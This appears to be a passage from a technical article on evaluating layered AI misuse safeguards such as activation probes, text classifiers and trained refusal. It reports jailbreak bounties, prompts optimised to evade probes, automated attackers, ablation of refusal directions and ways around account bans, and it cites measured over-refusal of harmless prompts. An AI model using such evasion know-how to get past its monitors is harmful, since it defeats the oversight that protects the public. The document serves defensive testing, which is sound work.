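In December 2025 the team ran this system in the background on live traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At ten million exchanges a day, that would be 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 at the first system's rate of 0.38%. This comparison overstates the progress, because the team's rebuilt copy of the first system refused only 0.073%, and two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one.

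Anthropic also paid testers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole set of questions. This set had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness, which the team defined as a strategy that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No tester got answers to all eight at that level.

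The testers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the rebuilt first system. At the older rate, they would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none if discoveries were independent. The evidence for improved robustness is therefore modest, and the two campaigns also differed in four of their eight questions and in their payments. The efficiency gain is much clearer, since the final system needs only 3.5% of the computing power of the rebuilt one.

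Google has deployed activation probes in Gemini, drawing on cyber-misuse experiments by Kramár and colleagues. Their preferred design has two thresholds. Prompts with low probe scores pass, those with high scores count as attacks, and a language model judges the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. OpenAI also uses two tiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first tier only checks whether the content concerns a sensitive subject such as biology.

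A cascade like Anthropic's counts as one layer, even though it contains two classifiers. The text classifier only reads exchanges that the probe escalates, so the system misses an attack whenever either stage does. Suppose the probe fails to escalate 10% of attacks and the text classifier misses 10% of the rest. The cascade misses 19% of attacks. Two independent classifiers with 10% miss rates would together miss 1% if each read every exchange and could block it. Anthropic limits this problem by setting the probe's threshold low, so the probe escalates about 110 exchanges for every one the system refuses.

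### How failures combine

When every layer reads every attack and any one of them can block it, an attack succeeds only if all of them miss it. With $M_i$ for a miss by layer $i$, the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(M_1, M_2, M_3) = P(M_1)\;P(M_2 \mid M_1)\;P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)$$

The second factor is the share of attacks that the second layer misses among those that got past the first. The third is the share that the third layer misses among those that got past both. If the layers fail independently, these conditional rates equal the ordinary miss rates, and three layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%$.

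Now suppose that the second layer misses 60% of what beats the first, and the third misses 80% of what beats both. The product is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 4.8\%$, which is 48 times as much. For 10,000 attacks:

| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the first layer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Also beat the second | 100 | 600 |
| Also beat the third | 10 | 480 |

Testing each layer separately could give the same results in both columns. In the right-hand column, the second layer still misses 10% of all attacks if it misses 400 of the 9,000 that the first layer stops. A developer who tested each layer alone and multiplied the miss rates would report 0.1% in both cases.

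The second and third layers are still worth having, since they reduce the share of attacks that gets through from 10% to 4.8%. In the worst case, all the layers miss the same attacks and the extra layers add nothing. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

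For two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint rate in terms of the correlation $\rho$ between their misses:

$$P(M_1, M_2) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both miss 10%, the joint miss rate is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. The 60% conditional rate in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint rate from 1% to 1.9%.

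Kramár's team found that its preferred probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks. From those two rates alone, the share that got past both could be anywhere from zero to 8.6%.

### Why layers miss the same attacks

Trained refusal and an activation monitor both depend on the model's representation of a request. Suppose a harmful request produces a reading of 5 along some direction, the model refuses when the reading is above 3, and the monitor flags anything above 2. An attack that lowers the reading to 1 gets past both safeguards, even if different teams built them. Bullwinkel's Crescendo replays suggest that a gradual conversation may have this effect. A detector like Yin's, which averages hundreds of components of the same model, could have the same weakness.

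Alotaibi and Ahmed put two such monitors in a seven-layer safeguard stack around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The probe on a middle layer of the model caught 89% of plain harmful prompts, and the probe on an early layer caught 21%. The researchers then optimised 100 prompts separately against each probe, and neither probe caught any of the prompts optimised against it. The attack had moved the middle probe's scores into its range for harmless prompts.

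The two probes' failures were also more strongly correlated than those of any other pair, at 0.646, but this does not show that shared activations cause shared failures. As a control, the researchers ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, and the results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.620. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, the probes' correlation could come entirely from the attack succeeding on the same requests each time.

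Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this alone makes layers fail together. Suppose two layers each miss 18% of easy requests and 2% of hard ones, and are otherwise independent. If half of the requests are easy, each layer misses 10% overall, but both miss the same request 1.64% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were fully independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the difficulty of a request explained about 71% of the average correlation between layers on Vicuna and 34% on the better-defended Llama 2 7B. The cause of the correlation doesn't affect how many attacks get through, but it does affect the remedy. Replacing a probe with a different kind of monitor won't help much if the layers fail together because some requests are ambiguous to every monitor.

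Layers can also fail on the same inputs even when they share no activations. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. Some of the safeguards were language models acting as judges, and one was a list of 174 text-matching rules. The test set included 560 actions that the safeguards should block.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
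|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| One judge and the rules | 10.5% and 13.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The second judge missed about half of what got past the first, whereas the rules missed only about 12% of what got past the judge. The rules were less accurate on their own, but adding them to the judge helped more than adding a second judge. Yang also extended the rules, which reduced their own miss rate by a fifth under a stricter way of counting misses. Adding the extension to a group of three judges didn't help, because it caught nothing they had let through.

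Nobody in Yang's experiment tried to evade the safeguards, and someone who knew the rules could word an action to avoid all of them. The rules missed 52.9% of one set of actions from outside their usual domain. The near-independence of rules and judges was therefore measured only on ordinary test data, and an attacker could remove its benefit.

The evidence for combining activation probes with text classifiers is more encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak tests and found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the small text classifier also blocked more attacks than combining two text classifiers, and used less compute. This happened even though a text classifier had labeled the probe's training data. The researchers chose the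 best weights for the combination using the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

A developer who already has a text classifier may gain more from a probe than from a second text classifier. Whether the probe also adds much to the model's own refusals is a separate question, because both depend on the model's activations. To find out, the developer needs to test the probe on attacks that have already got past those refusals, since neither a correlation between scores nor a test on plain harmful requests answers the question.

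Safeguards can also fail together for reasons unrelated to attacks. Dung and Mai compare seven approaches to making AI safe, from training on human feedback to methods based on interpretability, and tentatively conclude that many of them can fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is conceptual, and they don't measure failure rates. One of the conditions is that a company won't accept the trade-offs that safety requires. In a refusal stack, for example, complaints about over-refusal could lead a company to loosen every layer's threshold in the same week.

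### Estimating the conditional rates

The simplest method is to collect attacks that beat the first layer and count how many the second layer misses. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reports this kind of test. Reflection AI had an outside company's automated attacker try to obtain help with cyberattacks from its model Beam, and 8.27% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers then replayed the successful attacks with their activation probe running. By the end of the successful turn, the probe had failed to flag attacks amounting to 0.56% of all attempts. The probe's conditional miss rate was therefore

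$$P(M_{\text{probe}} \mid M_{\text{refusal}}) = \frac{0.56}{8.27} \approx 6.8\%$$

This is a good result for a layer that reads the activations of the same model that failed to refuse. It's also a best case, because the attacker received no feedback from the probe and had no reason to avoid it. The successes that the probe didn't flag were spread across 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, down from 77 before monitoring.

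A developer can measure the conditional rates for a whole stack in a similar way, by having each layer record its decision on every attack without blocking anything. Otherwise, a block by the first layer would hide what the others would have done. When the model refuses, the output classifier has no harmful text to detect, so the developer has to measure its conditional rate on conversations in which the model complied.

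Estimates quickly become less precise at later layers because fewer attacks reach them. In the earlier example, where the layers share failures, 100 of 1,000 attacks beat the first layer, and 60 of those also beat the second. If the third layer misses 48 of those 60, its estimated miss rate on attacks that beat the first two layers is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 88%. If the layers failed independently, only ten attacks would reach the third layer, too few to estimate its miss rate well. Testing a strong stack therefore takes far more attacks than testing a weak one.

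These verdicts all concern fixed prompts, and an attacker can design new prompts for the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements that developers might confuse:

- Attack each layer separately and compare which harmful requests succeed. This shows whether the same requests are vulnerable everywhere, but each layer faces different prompts.
- Give every layer the same prompts. This provides the conditional rates for those prompts.
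- Attack the assembled stack. This comes closest to what a real attacker would do.

Testing the layers separately poorly predicted how well they would work together. When the researchers attacked six layers one at a time, 47% of the requests succeeded against all six. When they attacked the six layers together, 57% succeeded. The best single layer let through 65% when attacked alone, so the other five did help, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested. The researchers also tested four pairs of layers, and no pair blocked more requests than its better layer did alone.

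The second measurement can also mislead. Several layers in the stack hardly ever blocked an optimised prompt, so their results matched on nearly every prompt. Two of them had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with the model running without a safeguard. A tester who left the undefended model out of the comparison might conclude that the two layers share a subtle weakness, when in fact neither had any effect.

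### Testing the whole stack

The test begins with a written threat model covering who the attacker is, what harm they want to cause and what access they have. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps for these evaluations. Clymer's team follows them, defining the attacker and the route to harm, describing the safeguards, evaluating them, and then making an argument from the results. The attacker they define is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. For a refusal stack, the developer should also state the languages, the maximum length of a conversation, and whether the attacker can obtain the model's weights. An attacker with the weights can remove every layer except the trained refusal, and may be able to remove that as well.

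The tester then disables each layer in turn and repeats the attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full seven-layer stack let through 2.3% of requests. Without its guard model, a separate classifier with eight billion parameters, it let through 57%. The guard alone let through 3.0%, so the other six layers added almost no measurable protection beyond the guard's. A second attack that needed far fewer resources raised the guard's rate to 19%, which shows that such a stack is vulnerable to new attacks on its main layer.

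It also helps to test each layer by itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a related problem, attempts to override a model's instructions so that it leaks protected information. A system with several defences leaked nothing in 5,000 attacks. When its output filter was removed, 23 attacks caused minor leaks. But the system also leaked nothing with the output filter as its only defence, so the other defences were only a backup against those attacks.

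Trained refusal is harder to disable because it's part of the model. A developer can run a version of the model without refusal training or ablate the known refusal directions, but either change also alters the activations that the monitor reads. To avoid this, the tester can record a harmful conversation with the altered model, feed the transcript to the deployed model, and read the monitor's scores on that model's activations. Reflection AI's researchers used the same technique to get activations for conversations written by other models. Such a test could show whether the monitor catches harm when refusal fails for a reason other than an attack on the activations. It can't replace a test with real jailbreaks, which may affect both layers.

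Next, skilled testers attack the complete stack over whole conversations, adapting to each reply. The results depend heavily on who attacks. In Reflection AI's experiments, two automated attackers pursued the same 100 harmful objectives on Beam with its defences fixed. With up to 256 queries per objective, an established method succeeded on 54% and the researchers' own agent on 84%. A developer who had used only the weaker attacker would have badly underestimated the risk. Anthropic saw a similar difference between groups of human testers. Nobody in its bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the version before the final one, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

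Clymer and colleagues list conditions that make a failure to break the stack more meaningful. The testers should have at least the skills, resources and information that a real attacker would have, and preferably more. The developer should pay them well for breaking the safeguards, and they should have no competing interest, such as shares in the company, that would make them want the safeguards to hold. The developer also shouldn't train the safeguards on the testers' attempts, beyond the routine patching that real users' attacks would prompt, because the safeguards would then look stronger against these testers than against anyone else.

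Account bans need a separate test. If the company banned testers as it would ban users, they would spend much of their time getting new accounts and would find fewer weaknesses in the other layers. Clymer's team therefore lets testers continue after a bannable offence but adds a time penalty to their results. A second group of testers estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the testers can't use. Suppose a harmful project needs 40 answers, each answer takes three hours to obtain, and an attacker has to replace a banned account four times, which takes five hours each time. The project then takes $40 \times 3 + 4 \times 5 = 140$ hours.

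False alarms also have to be measured on the assembled stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each layer by itself on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and at least one layer led to a refusal on 60 of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that were answered when each layer ran alone. Two of the layers change the prompt or the instructions, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a second set of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, the stack refused 398 of 400.

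A developer should measure false alarm rates on both ordinary traffic and harmless conversations about sensitive topics, because the rates are usually much lower on ordinary traffic. Kramár's preferred probe flagged 0.7% of everyday coding prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Professionals who defend computer systems would therefore face most of the false alarms. The test conversations should be real where possible, because thresholds set on synthetic chats can transfer very poorly.

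Small error rates also add up over an account's many sessions. Reflection AI's probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them very long. If false alarms were independent, a programmer with 100 such sessions would have about a 43% chance of at least one. A company can't treat a single flag as evidence of misuse, and its reviewers need to know how many flags an innocent heavy user would get.

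Testers should repeat the tests after every model update, including those that measure the conditional rates, which can change even if a separate text classifier and its miss rate stay the same. They should also record which version actually answered. Yang requested one model as a judge and found that an older version had handled 50 of 112 batches. In most of those cases, only a field in the log showed the switch.

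The connections between layers also need testing. Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, since even a perfect classifier can't block anything if the system fails to call it. Tests that run each classifier separately on stored text would miss these faults.

### Turning the results into a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds for misuse: those based on the model not being capable enough to cause the harm, and those based on the safeguards being sufficient for a model that is. A stack of refusal features, probes and classifiers belongs in the second kind.

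Clymer's example starts from the claim that the assistant doesn't raise a stated risk above a threshold, and breaks it into smaller claims that someone can check. Applied to a refusal stack, the main ones would be these:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The test requests represent the harm in question | Review by experts in that field |
| The tested stack is no stronger than the deployed one | The same model version, thresholds and connections, confirmed from logs |
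| The testers are at least as capable as the attackers in the threat model | Their record, budget, information and pay |
| The estimate for account bans is cautious | A separate team's attempts to regain access |
| The developer will respond in time if a safeguard fails | A deadline, continued testing, and simulations of a sudden failure |

The argument makes hidden assumptions easier to find. If a developer calculated the stack's miss rate by multiplying separate rates, they would have to claim explicitly that the layers fail independently and support that claim with the conditional rates. If they measured the assembled stack directly, the argument doesn't need that claim. Evidence about the refusal features can still support the argument, for example by explaining why the activation monitor should keep working when refusal fails, but a test of the whole stack is stronger evidence.

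Clymer and colleagues connect the test results to actual risk by estimating how much time the safeguards add to a harmful project and how many people would still be willing to attempt it. In the earlier example, 140 extra hours might deter someone who would have spent two weeks on the project, but not someone prepared to spend a year. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that making every assumption cautious could burden companies needlessly by producing too many alarms.

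The estimate also goes out of date. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the 140 hours may shrink to almost nothing for everyone else. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release, buys jailbreaks that a novice could afford, and promises to correct the problem or restrict access within a month. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards suddenly failed, so a month was soon enough. That result depends on the harmful project taking a long time. If someone could complete it within days of the jailbreak appearing, the harm would occur well before the deadline. Clymer's team leaves that case as an open problem.
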